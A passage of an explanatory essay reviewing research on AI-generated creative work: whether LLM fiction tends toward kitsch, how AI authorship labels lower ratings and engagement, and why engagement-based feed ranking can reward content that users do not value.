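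But human approval isn't the only cause. One version of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety when it learned to imitate answers by two other AI models, before any tuning on preferences. That step removed an average of 62% of the original variety across 15 kinds of task, and the preference step removed only another 4%. In another version, the preference step removed 23%, but some of the preferences came from an AI judge.

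A cliché can also have a specific source. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how two researchers traced a stock pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some combinations of model and training data made the output too varied. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that training leads almost necessarily to convention.

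Klinge and colleagues extend their argument to pictures, video and music, but only insofar as developers train those models to reproduce likely patterns and perhaps to satisfy human preferences. If a company tuned an image model on quick ratings of how attractive pictures look, the fluency research suggests that the model would produce clear, typical pictures with an obvious subject. The glossy style that Alexander mostly kept out of his art test fits that expectation, but this doesn't show what caused the style.

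### Do readers find AI stories kitschy?

Klinge and colleagues also ran an experiment with ten stories of about 500 words, chosen from the winners of a flash fiction competition so that some were kitschier than others. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, summarised each story's theme in under 20 words, then wrote a new story from the summary alone.

In one of the human stories, Tom sits on a park bench sipping from a hidden bottle and remembers drunkenly screaming for Bella in a children's playground. In GPT-4o's version, Sam sits in an armchair with whiskey in one hand and a small stuffed lion in the other. The story ends with him resolving to honour his dead daughter's memory by trying to change.

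In a pilot study, 60 people read pairs of stories without being told who wrote them and picked the kitschier one. They had also explained what they meant by "kitsch", and their definitions fell into four main groups. Choices differed greatly between these groups, though overall people picked the AI story 50.7% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

In the main study, 101 new readers each chose one of those four definitions and applied it to five pairs of stories. They also said which story they enjoyed more, and chose the AI story in 67% of ratings. They judged the AI story kitschier in 59.5% of ratings, but this figure again depended on the definition. The last two columns are estimates from the team's statistical model.

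| Definition of kitsch | Readers | Called the AI story kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more, having called it kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more, having called the human one kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged content | 35 | 85.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| Easy to understand | 17 | 70.6% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 28.6% | 90.7% |
| Niche or ironic taste | 27 | 42.2% | 71.9% | 64.1% |

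Which story readers called kitsch depended on what they took the word to mean. Those who took it to mean emotionally charged content looked for familiar feelings and attempts to provoke an emotional response, and they usually found these in the AI version. Those who took it to mean bad art looked for the worse story, and they usually named the human one because most people enjoyed the AI story more.

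Klinge and colleagues suggest that people may like the AI stories because they are kitschy. They point to readers who chose a definition of kitsch as easy to understand. When these readers called the AI story kitschier, they preferred it 80% of the time. But their definition also described kitsch as "skillfully written and pleasant to read", so calling a story kitschy partly meant calling it enjoyable. The definition of kitsch as bad art had the opposite problem, since it included stories that are "not fun to read".

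The team's method of producing the stories may also have made GPT-4o look kitschier. The summary of Tom's story mentioned a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair" but left out the park bench, so only the stock emotion remained. A human writer who had only that summary might have used a stuffed lion too. The experiment needed a third set of stories, written by people from the same summaries.

The 67% is also less precise than the team's 95% confidence interval of 62.6% to 71.0% implies. The team treated all 505 ratings as independent, but each reader gave five of them and there were only ten pairs of stories. The preference is probably real for these stories, but ten stories from one model can't show how often readers would prefer AI fiction in general.

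### Can AI avoid kitsch?

Klinge and colleagues write that they can hardly imagine a training method that would fix the problem, but prompting already helps a little. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several answers at once, with a probability for each, they got 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on its own sets of questions, this method did no better than asking for many answers without probabilities, so the probabilities may not matter much. Making a model choose words more randomly is less useful, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that it adds more incoherence than novelty.

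Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't fix the loss of variety on their own. However, the change they examined most closely was switching off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is different from asking for unusual stories. Stories can also be varied without being original, since a bear with an office job, for example, is a fairly conventional joke.

Fine-tuning is a stronger counterexample. GPT-4o also wrote the story about Sam and the lion, yet most of the trained writers in the prose experiment preferred its writing after it was fine-tuned on a particular author's books. So the kitsch in Klinge and colleagues' stories may come from GPT-4o's default style, and doesn't show that language models in general must produce kitsch. They could reply that imitating an established author is itself kitsch, because it borrows a style that somebody else had to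 invent. That would be a fair point about originality, but they would still have to accept that the writing needn't be sentimental or easy.

They also accept that a person with original ideas can use AI to make art. Their claim covers only work made with no human involvement, so it excludes much of what people call slop, including *Fruit Love Island*, whose creator claimed to write the scripts.

Their remaining argument is that a language model has no inner life and therefore nothing to communicate, so what it writes on its own lacks artistic value. The experiment doesn't test this philosophical claim. Readers said which story was kitschier and which they enjoyed, but nobody asked whether either story had changed how they thought about guilt or grief, which is what Kulka's third criterion requires. Researchers could ask readers that a week later, though the answers wouldn't settle whether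 a machine can intend anything.

A kitschy story doesn't have to be worthless either. Schmalzried distinguishes between being kitsch and being kitschy, and argues that a kitschy work can still be art. Many people would call Klimt's *The Kiss* both kitschy and art.

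## How much does an AI label change judgement and behaviour?

People usually rate a work slightly lower if they think AI made it, even when the work is the same. The effect on their behaviour is less consistent. TikTok posts with an AI label get somewhat fewer likes, but in several experiments the label made no measurable difference to what people would share or pay.

### Same work, different maker

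Researchers measure the effect of a label by showing people the same works and changing only the stated maker. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people each rated 28 images, with 14 chosen at random to be labelled as AI-made and the rest as human-made. Each image was labelled as AI-made for some people and human-made for others, so the images can't explain a difference in average ratings. Many of the labels in such experiments have to be false. In *Where does the bias begin?*, for instance, every painting was AI-made, including those that the researchers presented as human work.

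The AI disclosure penalty is the fall in ratings that an AI label causes. In the experiment with 28 images, the AI label lowered people's ratings of every quality, even brightness, and most of all how expensive the image seemed. The overall effect was a Cohen's d of 0.51, which is conventionally moderate, but the average gap was only 0.18 points. The d is this large despite the small gap because each person rated images under both labels, and the calculation divides the average gap by how much the gap varies from person to person, which is usually much less than the ratings themselves vary. This kind of d isn't directly comparable with one from an experiment where each person sees a single label.

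Studies that change the work along with the label are much harder to interpret. The 15 viewers in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) rated their likelihood of sharing a fully AI-generated example at 1.33 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for an example without AI. But the images and their presentation also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the label.

### Pictures, stories and music

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which averages effects across the available experiments. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on how viewers perceived a work (six studies) and on their emotions and evaluations (27 studies). It had a moderate negative effect on the knowledge and meaning involved in viewing (26 studies). So a label seems to reduce a picture's meaning to viewers more than its immediate appeal. The effects varied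 in size with the viewers' age and the style of art, among other things, and a lot of variation remained unexplained. De Rooij therefore doubts that audiences hold a uniform bias against all AI art.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on writing, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Most participants read a poem or story by ChatGPT, and the researchers told some of them that AI had written it and others that a person had. According to *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, the AI label lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average, an effect size (d) of 0.24, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. With an effect of that size, if one reader is told a person wrote a text and another is told AI wrote it, the first will rate it higher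 about 57 times in 100.

The team tried many ways to remove the penalty, but none reliably reduced it. They tested first-person and third-person stories, poetry and prose, and happy and sad subjects. They asked some readers to judge artistry and others to judge objective quality and coherence. Some readers first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities.

Two factors seemed to change the effect of the AI label, but repeat experiments didn't confirm either. The study's *Online Appendix* describes an experiment in which readers enjoyed stories about aliens equally under both labels (4.55 and 4.56 out of 7), perhaps because such stories depend less on human experience. A repeat with new stories didn't find this exception. In another experiment, giving the AI a name, a gender and a portrait made the penalty larger, but two repeats found no such effect. When researchers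 try this many variations, a few will appear to work by luck, so the repeats are an important strength of the project.

Readers marked a story down about as much when they thought a person had written it using AI as when they thought AI had written it. The study showed each of 1,572 people one of five stories that had won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022, all presumably written without AI. Compared with readers who thought a person had written the story alone, those who thought AI had written it rated its appeal 0.393 points lower, and those who thought a person had used AI rated it 0.390 points lower.

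Not every experiment finds a penalty for the AI label. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read a story of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 when the story carried a human author's name, 4.52 when it carried Claude's, and 4.37 when it carried neither. None of these differences was statistically reliable. But the gap between the human and AI labels was about d = 0.14, and the experiment was too small to detect even the average penalty in Raj and colleagues' studies, so the two results are compatible.

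The low score for the unlabelled story suggests that naming a human author may raise ratings. Most experiments compare an AI label with a human one, so some of the gap they find may come from this bonus. On social media, the usual alternative to an AI label is no label.

People often imagine a story while listening to instrumental music, and an AI label can make this less likely. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, played eight one-minute piano clips to 300 people. Four were by composers such as Beethoven and Mozart, and four came from AI software that had used those pieces as a model. As each clip played, the screen showed its composer as "Human" or "AI", and half of these labels were false. Listeners imagined a story for 57% of clips with the human label and 50% of clips with the AI label. They also found the experience slightly less engaging with the AI label,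 rating it 3.23 out of 6 compared with 3.42. Whether a human or AI had actually composed the music made no detectable difference.

Wu and Holmes had already found, in an experiment without labels, that listeners imagined fewer stories when they suspected a computer had composed the piece. But the listeners may have suspected a computer because they imagined fewer stories, just as people's liking for their favourite pictures may have shaped their guesses about the maker in Chen and colleagues' data. Assigning the labels at random removes this ambiguity.

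### What an average penalty means

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing*, found that people responded somewhat worse to AI than to a human on average (d = −0.21). It combined 440 effects from 172 studies with 76,142 participants. It covers consumers' responses to AI in general, including in healthcare and finance, and only 81 of the effects concern entertainment and lifestyle.

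The 95% confidence interval for this average runs from −0.29 to −0.14. It is narrow because the average rests on so many studies, but it doesn't tell a researcher what to expect from the next one. The true effect can differ between studies, since people may react differently to a robot and to a playlist. A prediction interval allows for this by estimating where the true effect in a new, comparable study is likely to fall:

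$$\text{prediction interval} = \bar{d} \pm t\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average effect, τ² is the variance of the true effects, and SE is the standard error, which measures uncertainty about the average. The multiplier *t* is about 1.97 for a 95% interval. With Zehnle and colleagues' estimates, the calculation is

$$-0.21 \pm 1.97\sqrt{0.25 + 0.0015} = -0.21 \pm 0.99$$

which gives an interval from −1.20 to 0.78. By the usual rule of thumb, this stretches from a very large penalty to a nearly large gain. A new study's reported result could fall outside even this range, because it would also contain its own sampling error.

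Almost all of the interval's width comes from variation in the true effects between studies (τ²), so adding more participants to the same studies would hardly narrow it. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third are above zero, and about 28% are penalties of 0.5 or more. An experiment that finds a benefit from an AI label may therefore reflect a real benefit rather than chance, and the average of −0.21 is a poor forecast for any particular product.

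The effect varied partly with the type of AI, the human it was compared with, and the date. The average effect was −0.83 for robots. It was −0.27 when AI was compared with a human expert and 0.01 when it was compared with a non-expert. Effects from 2015 to 2019 averaged −0.42, and later ones averaged −0.12. The abstract of *Not all AI is created equal* also reports smaller effects in more realistic studies, but the 21 effects from field settings averaged −0.25, which is no smaller than the rest.

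The prediction interval would probably be much narrower for labels on short stories alone, because nearly all of Raj and colleagues' results were in the same direction.

### Why do people mark AI work down?

Researchers have proposed several explanations. People may think that AI work took less effort or is inauthentic. They may also miss the sense of connection with a maker, or believe that creativity belongs to humans.

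Raj and colleagues favour the explanation that an AI label lowers ratings by making writing seem less authentic. They base this on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor. Across the eight experiments that measured authenticity, the label lowered ratings by 0.327 points, and the analysis attributed 0.292 points of that drop to the writing seeming less authentic.

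One of these experiments, with 2,753 readers, shows how the calculation works. For stories told in the third person, the AI label lowered perceived authenticity by 0.440 points. Among readers who saw the same label, each extra point of authenticity went with 0.549 points more enjoyment. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.242 points, slightly more than the whole penalty of 0.237. The same method can be applied to other impressions that the team measured:

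| Possible cause | Change when readers saw the AI label | Extra enjoyment per point | Share of the penalty passing through it | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | −0.440 | 0.549 | −0.242 | +0.004 |
| Emotional response | −0.389 | 0.549 | −0.214 | −0.023 |
| Meaningfulness | −0.363 | 0.527 | −0.191 | −0.046 |
| Effort | −1.229 | 0.439 | −0.540 | +0.303 |

Authenticity appears to explain all of the penalty, emotional response 90% of it, and effort more than twice the full amount. The four impressions together add up to five times the actual penalty because they overlap, as readers who enjoy a story tend to rate everything about it more highly.

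The column for extra enjoyment is weaker evidence of cause. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so we know the label changed these impressions, but a reader who is bored by a story may call it inauthentic as a result, and authenticity wasn't randomly assigned. Raj and colleagues favour authenticity as the explanation because it accounted for the penalty in every experiment where they measured it, and it remained linked to ratings after they allowed for the other impressions. It is a good candidate, but to show that it is a cause, someone would have to vary how authentic a work seems while leaving the AI label in place.

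The evidence for effort as an explanation is more direct. People think AI work takes less effort. Todasco and Cesare's readers estimated that the same story took 148 minutes to write when it had a human's name on it and 6 minutes when it had Claude's (these are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large guesses). Among readers who saw Claude's name, those who gave longer estimates enjoyed the story more, with a correlation of 0.37. But the label changed the estimates by a factor of 23 and hardly changed the ratings, which weakens the case for effort as the main cause.

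Two other projects varied how much effort the work appeared to take. *Humans versus AI* describes an earlier experiment in which people were less biased against AI art after watching videos of robots physically making it. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) found that AI disclosures on social media reduced engagement less when their wording signalled more effort. Both results have other possible explanations. A robot with a brush gives viewers a visible maker, and a creator who describes working hard on a video also reminds viewers that a person was involved.

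Connection with a maker may therefore be part of the same explanation. Carney and colleagues found that disclosures weakened viewers' "parasocial connection", their one-sided emotional bond with a creator who doesn't know them, partly because the creator seemed to have made less effort. In McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, people also thought that creators who worked with AI put in less effort than those who worked with another person. They judged the creators who worked with AI more negatively, but didn't reliably rate their work lower.

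Wu and Holmes's listeners perceived less intention to express something in music with the AI label. Those who perceived such an intention were more likely to imagine a story, but this part of the analysis was exploratory and, like the authenticity result, correlational.

The belief that creativity is human has the least direct evidence as an explanation for the penalty. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, people with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had an AI label, while the label made no such difference among people with a high opinion of AI. But these groups may differ in many other ways, so their opinion of AI may not be the cause. Raj and colleagues used the articles about AI's abilities to improve readers' opinion of AI, but the penalty didn't shrink. In two further experiments, a sense that AI threatened readers' own identity didn't explain the penalty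 either. None of these experiments tried to change the belief that stories ought to come from people, which someone can hold even if they accept that AI writes brilliantly.

### Likes and shares

Most of the evidence so far consists of ratings. The best evidence on actual behaviour comes from TikTok, where Carney and colleagues compared audience responses to posts before and after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content. Their data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Posts with a disclosure received about 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one, and about 7% less engagement overall, according to Sherlock Comms' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*.

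These labels weren't assigned at random, and creators who disclose AI use may also make less appealing posts for other reasons. Comparing similar posts may not account for all of those reasons. Carney and colleagues therefore also ran eight preregistered experiments and found that disclosure reduced engagement in those too. Concerns about content quality didn't explain the drop.

Other experiments have found no change. In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) showed 911 people social media posts with one of ten label designs or no label. The labels made people more likely to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but didn't significantly change whether people said they would like, comment on or share it. But if the 11 groups were equal in size, each had only about 80 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a fall of 7%.

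The exact wording may not matter much either. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people saw AI-generated images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. More detail made the labels seem more transparent but didn't affect engagement. This is reassuring for a platform choosing between a short label and a long one, but it doesn't show that adding a label has no downside.

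The biggest losses come from two online experiments at Copenhagen Business School by Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer. They showed almost 700 people identical posts labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Some posts were emotional, such as a travel influencer sharing a sunset, and others were informative, such as a description of a new product. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, gives these approximate falls in emotional engagement, in percentage points, compared with the human label:

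| Type of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 24 | 46 |
| Informative | 13 | 27 |

People were also less willing to like and share the labelled posts. The pattern fits the idea that a label damages a sense of connection, because people presumably care more about who wrote a post about a personal moment than about who wrote a product description. The evidence is indirect, though, because emotional and informative posts differ in other ways.

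When the researchers revealed the AI involvement only after people had seen an emotional post, the loss shrank by about 13 points for AI-enhanced posts but did not change for fully AI-generated ones. Wessel suggests that people feel deceived when they learn afterwards that there was never a human creator.

In these experiments, the penalty for using AI to improve a post was about half the penalty for using it to make the whole post. But readers in Raj and colleagues' research penalised human–AI collaboration as heavily as AI alone. The descriptions may explain the difference. "AI-enhanced" suggests that a person made something and then polished it with AI, while a story written by someone "using an AI model" could be almost entirely the model's work.

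The falls in Copenhagen were several times larger than the one on TikTok. The measures differ, but another likely reason is that people in an experiment notice the label. Even so, Todasco and Cesare had to exclude 14% of their participants because they couldn't say who the stated author was a few minutes after reading the name. Labels in an ordinary feed can be tiny. Wessel says many are easy to overlook, and cites Meta's figures as showing that only about 0.006% of users interacted with them.

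The small average fall on TikTok may therefore hide a large effect on a minority of viewers. If only one viewer in five noticed the label and the rest behaved as usual, an overall fall of 7% would mean a fall of 35% among those who noticed. More visible labels might then reduce engagement further. YouTube announced in May 2026 that it would make its AI labels much more prominent, and EU rules requiring labels on certain AI content took effect that August. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which examines whether and how platforms label AI content, cites research in which users said they would like all of it labelled. It also points out that a loss of engagement could discourage creators from disclosing their use of AI.

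### When a label increases engagement

Lau reports in *This Video Was Made by AI* that, in one experiment, an AI label strengthened people's stated intention to engage with a video but lowered their rating of its quality. Hao Chen, Pingping Wang and Shuaikang Hao showed 479 people on a Chinese survey platform a screenshot of a TikTok video introducing a product. Half of them saw a headline at the top stating that the content was AI-generated.

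Lau's explanation is that novelty attracts people quickly, while closer thought makes them more critical. The label's effect on perceived quality also depended on what people thought of AI, and was positive among those who considered it highly capable.

People may respond differently to a screenshot than to a video, and saying they would engage with something is easier than doing it. If novelty caused the gain, it should also fade as AI videos become common. Still, a gain is well within Zehnle and colleagues' prediction interval, and curiosity about a new technology is a plausible reason to click.

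Labels may also leave some responses unchanged. In a survey of 1,601 Americans by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, an AI label didn't make messages less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). Someone can be convinced by an argument without caring much who wrote it, but authorship probably matters more to readers of a poem.

### Time and money

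If people value human work more, they should be willing to give up something for it. Abel and Johnson (2025) tested this in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, using a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. All 654 American participants read a short biography of Brown. Half then learned that ChatGPT had written the story, while the others were left to assume that Brown had.

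The researchers interrupted the story halfway through and asked participants how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend transcribing text for it. The researchers then drew a price at random. Only participants who had offered at least that much paid the price and got the ending. People do best by stating what the ending is worth to them, because their offer determines whether they buy but not what they pay.

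The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. But the average offer, about 18 cents, differed by only 0.2 cents between the groups, and the time people were willing to work differed by 0.04 minutes. Reading time was about 2% shorter with the AI label, also not a reliable difference. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, the label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but did not significantly change their offers.

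Abel and Johnson conclude that a professed bias against AI may not affect what people do. However, people who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered only 4.8 cents more, so a fall of 0.28 standard deviations would predict a drop of about 1.3 cents, which an experiment of this size would probably miss. Participants had also read half of the story before they made their offers, so curiosity about the ending may have outweighed doubts about the author. A shopper who sees the label before starting might never begin.

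Raj and colleagues gave people a similar choice in one experiment, letting them give up a 10-cent bonus for another writing sample. The AI label made no significant difference to their choices. But the plain AI label hadn't reliably lowered the story's appeal in that experiment either, so there was little reason to expect it to affect purchases.

Music may be different. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes a working paper by the economists Jana Friedrichsen, Julia Schwarz and Michel Clement, in which listeners were willing to pay less for music once they knew it was AI-generated. Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop.

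### What the penalty measures

An AI disclosure penalty is not evidence that AI work is poor, because the work is identical under both labels. The same prize-winning stories appealed less when readers thought AI had written them. Raj told Dolan for *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) that the research "does not speak to the quality of AI-generated creative goods at all".

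Wu and Holmes's listeners imagined fewer stories when the music was labelled "AI", whether or not the label was true. They were responding to what they had been told about the composer rather than to flaws they heard in the music, so the effect isn't evidence that audiences can detect poor work.

The penalty measures how much people care about believing that a person made something. This may be partly because they value human origin for its own sake, and partly because they expect AI work to be worse. People can penalise the AI label and still prefer how AI work looks or reads. Abel and Johnson cite a poetry study in which readers rated poems lower when told they were AI-generated, but rated the poems that actually were AI-generated higher than the human-written ones.

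In Porter and Machery's blind test, readers rated the AI poems 1.12 points higher than the human ones on a 7-point scale. In Raj and colleagues' studies, an AI label lowered ratings by an average of about a third of a point. The comparison is rough because the readers and texts were different, but a label effect of that size would reduce an advantage like the one in the poetry test without removing it.

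Researchers would have to vary quality as well as the label to learn whether people reject slop because it is poor. They could have an independent panel sort AI videos into good and bad, then show each video with an AI label to some people and with a human label to others. If audiences notice poor quality, they should rate the bad videos lower under both labels. The label should affect ratings more than quality does if audiences mainly care about origin.

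## Why does ranking by engagement reward content people do not value?

People often keep watching things they don't think are worth their time, and a feed optimised for engagement ranks clips higher for that viewing. The gap between what people watch and what they value depends on the content, and in some tests it was small.

### Scarce attention

In a 1971 essay, the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* quotes the rest of the sentence, which adds that people then need to divide their attention efficiently among too many sources. Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (2018) cites Simon's point that consumers bear more of the burden of information. A forty-second clip might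 cost its maker 50 cents, but a million people who watch it to the end spend more than 11,000 hours on it in total.

Users of X (formerly Twitter) create about 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A typical user sees roughly one post in a million, so the platform has to choose which posts to show. Platforms make money from advertising by keeping people entertained, but entertainment is too vague a goal for choosing the next post. Engagement is more practical because platforms can record it for every view.

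Asking people what they think produces far less data than tracking their engagement. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-click satisfaction question at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The question appeared on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those led to a response, which is less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

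Ranking by engagement therefore relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. If someone watches the puppy clip to the end, the platform infers that they wanted to see it and would like more of the same.

### When watching isn't wanting

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out what happens when this assumption fails. They imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

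Their model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item it has just seen, and a reflective self, which considers whether to stay. Only the reflective self's satisfaction counts as the user's utility (how much good the session does them). Four numbers describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the same time.
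- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants to go on.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to impulse, in which case the user moves straight to the next one without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

First, let *L* be the expected number of items that the user actually wants. The user sees one item and, with probability *q*, returns to the starting position. So *L* = 1 + *qL*, which gives *L* = 1/(1 − *q*).

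Once the reflective self has had enough, impulse can still keep the user there. Call the expected number of extra items *M*. With probability *p* the user sees one more item and then faces the same chance again, so *M* = *p*(1 + *M*), which gives *M* = *p*/(1 − *p*). Adding the two parts gives the expected length of a session:

$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each wanted item is worth *v* but uses up time worth *W*, so the user gains *v* − *W*. Each extra item is worth nothing to the reflective self and still uses up the time, so the user loses *W*:

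$$\text{utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Suppose *q* is 0.9, *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. The user wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each, for a total of 5. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
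| 0.9 | 9 | 19, if the user visits | −4 |

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 makes sessions 27% longer but removes three-quarters of their benefit to the user. At 0.9, a user who foresees the result stays away, so engagement drops to zero. A platform that adjusts *p* to maximize session length will therefore choose 5/6, where users watch 15 items and are no better off than if they had never opened the app.

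Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Advertising revenue may make the problem worse, but a charity running a feed on the same data could make the same mistake.

The user tolerated the four extra items at *p* = 0.8, but in the viewing records they look the same as the ten the user wanted.

In the model, users know how much good an average visit does them. Real people may underestimate how long they will stay, in which case they would keep coming back at *p* = 0.9 and regret it every time, and the platform would get no warning. The model also leaves out habits, although repeated use might make people more impulsive. Nothing in the model is specific to AI. Easy work that gives quick pleasure plausibly has a high *p*, but so does a celebrity gossip video made by people.

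### Longer sessions can also be better ones

Kleinberg and colleagues call the range of *p*, *q* and *v* that a platform's content can offer its "content manifold". Whether higher engagement helps users depends on which of these variables changes.

From the same 11-item session, a platform could also reach 14 items by raising *q* to about 0.92 and leaving *p* at 0.5. The user would then want 13 items and watch one extra. Utility would rise from 4 to 5.5, whereas it fell to 1 when the platform raised *p* instead. Someone who saw only the session lengths couldn't tell which change the platform had made.

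Making content more moreish can also benefit users, because people often enjoy gripping content more. Suppose that value (*v*) rises with moreishness (*p*), so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. With no moreishness, the user watches 10 items and gets a utility of 5. At *p* = 0.5, the user watches 11 items and gets the maximum utility of 6. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero at a *p* of just under 0.9, when the user watches between 18 and 19 items. In this example, a platform that increases engagement a little helps its users, but increasing it much further removes the benefit.

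Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even when people are not acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may keep people watching for longer than one short video that answers their question, because the answer takes longer to reach. In the model, the series has a higher *q* but a lower *v* than the short video.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly the best policy for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. The second condition is unlikely to hold in a feed that mixes carefully made films with content generated in a minute, unless viewers value both about equally.

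A platform can look for signs of how moreish its content is. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, moreishness has probably increased. Autoplay offers another clue because it removes a moment when users might have decided, on reflection, to stop. If turning it on increases viewing of gossip videos much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip videos are probably more moreish.

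### What users say about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with its users' stated preferences in February 2023. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

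Users liked the tweets selected by the engagement ranking slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, which is well below what researchers usually call a small effect. Among political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations. Despite this weak overall preference for the ranked tweets, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one in Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite.

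The audit is weaker evidence against engagement ranking than critics sometimes suggest, because users disliked the ranking's choices only in politics. It also can't show whether people engage with sentimental AI clips more than they value them, since people may read an angry political tweet because it upsets them but watch a sentimental clip because it is mildly pleasant.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested an alternative to ranking by engagement more directly, in an experiment with 6,488 people. They built recommendation systems that targeted either what a person actually preferred or what they would ideally prefer. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and considered their time better spent. Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts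 this pattern when a platform reduces moreishness, although the benefits in this experiment were self-reported.

Meta has tried something similar on a much larger scale. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company asked randomly chosen users of its short-video feed how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb classed a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The company then trained a model to predict the survey answers and added its predictions to the ranking.

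Meta tested adding users' stated interest to its existing ranking formula, which gave a modest boost to videos likely to interest them. In the test, on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement also rose, by 5.2%, and the feed contained less generic popular content. So this platform could please users more without losing any of their time. The trade-off in Khambatta's experiment may not have appeared here because Meta only added to its formula and did not replace engagement as the goal.

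Meta asked viewers whether videos matched their interests, and a devoted viewer of AI fruit dramas could truthfully say that another one did. A feed that follows such answers should contain fewer videos that people watch for no particular reason, but the videos won't necessarily be better.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) found that its young American participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the rating company NewsGuard considers unreliable. When they arranged a feed to match an imaginary user's values, it was higher in quality than a feed built for engagement, and they judged it more satisfying. However, the study had only 20 participants, and the researchers deliberately left out people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences. Participants were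 also choosing news for someone else, which is easier than reading high-quality news themselves.

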